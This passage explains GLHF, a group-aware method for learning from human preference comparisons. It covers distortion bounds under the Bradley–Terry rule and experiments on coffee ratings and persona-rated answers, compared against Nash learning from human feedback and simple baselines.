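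The error in this guarantee depends on the number of comparisons from the group. If T users each make one comparison and group k is a share p_k of them, the error is roughly proportional to 1/√(T p_k), while the number of groups has only a logarithmic effect. The constants are so large that, with four possible answers, six groups, 95% confidence and the limit on distance used in the experiments below, the formula gives an error below 0.1 only when a group has nearly 200,000 members.

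The second guarantee concerns welfare, the average satisfaction of a group's members on a scale from 0 to 1. Brodkey and colleagues measure it by distortion, which is the welfare a group would have under its best fixed distribution divided by the welfare it actually gets. A distortion of 1.25 means the group gets 80% of what that distribution would give it. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule with sensitivity b to differences in satisfaction, then with enough data each group's distortion is at most

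(b/2) × (e^b + 1)/(e^b − 1).

This is 1.08 when b = 1 and 2.07 when b = 4, and it keeps growing with b. The more reliably people choose the answer they like better, the less information their choices give about how much better they like it. Suppose that b = 4 and that 17% of users get a satisfaction of 1 from answer X and nothing from any other answer. The remaining 83% get nothing from X and 0.1 from each of the others. Votes between any two answers then split almost exactly evenly, so the comparisons don't show that X's average satisfaction of 0.17 is about twice the 0.083 that each of the others gives.

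No algorithm can improve on this limit in the worst case, but useful groups can have a distortion much closer to 1. If the 17% formed a named group, its members would all have the same favourite answer. A group like that has a distortion close to 1 once it has supplied enough comparisons, provided the policy is allowed to move far enough from the reference to give that answer.

Brodkey and colleagues' main experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and trained no language model. They turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison for training, and used the ratings of people left out of training to measure welfare. The six overlapping groups were everybody and five groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second experiment, a language model playing sixteen personas rated six answers to the question of why the sky is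 blue.

| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everybody as one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probability for every option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning from human feedback is designed to find the one distribution that no other distribution beats across the whole population. In the coffee experiment, the worst-served group under this method got about 78% of the welfare it would have had under its own best distribution, compared with about 93% under GLHF. Most of GLHF's improvement came from using the groups, since the same algorithm without them reached only 1.25.

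Picking a coffee at random (last row) gave a worst-group distortion of 1.12, better than either method that learned one distribution for everybody. Those methods raised average welfare by moving towards the majority's favourites, which lowered welfare in several groups. GLHF improved on random choice by only 0.04. Its advantage was much larger with the written answers, where random choice picked one of two factually wrong answers a third of the time.

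In these runs, people always chose the option they had rated higher, with ties broken at random. The bound on distortion is infinite in that case, so the results have no guarantee. When the simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry rule with b = 4, GLHF's worst-group distortion on coffee was 1.09, below the bound of 2.07.

GLHF needs a user's groups every time it answers, whereas MaxMin-RLHF needs them only in training. The extra information lets GLHF do better than any single policy that treats all users alike. If half of users want only answer 1 and the other half want only answer 2, any fixed distribution over the two answers satisfies people half the time on average, while a policy that is given each user's group can satisfy everybody. A chatbot with user accounts may have this information from settings or saved conversations. A system that writes one public notice for everybody cannot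 use it, and a lender may not be allowed to.
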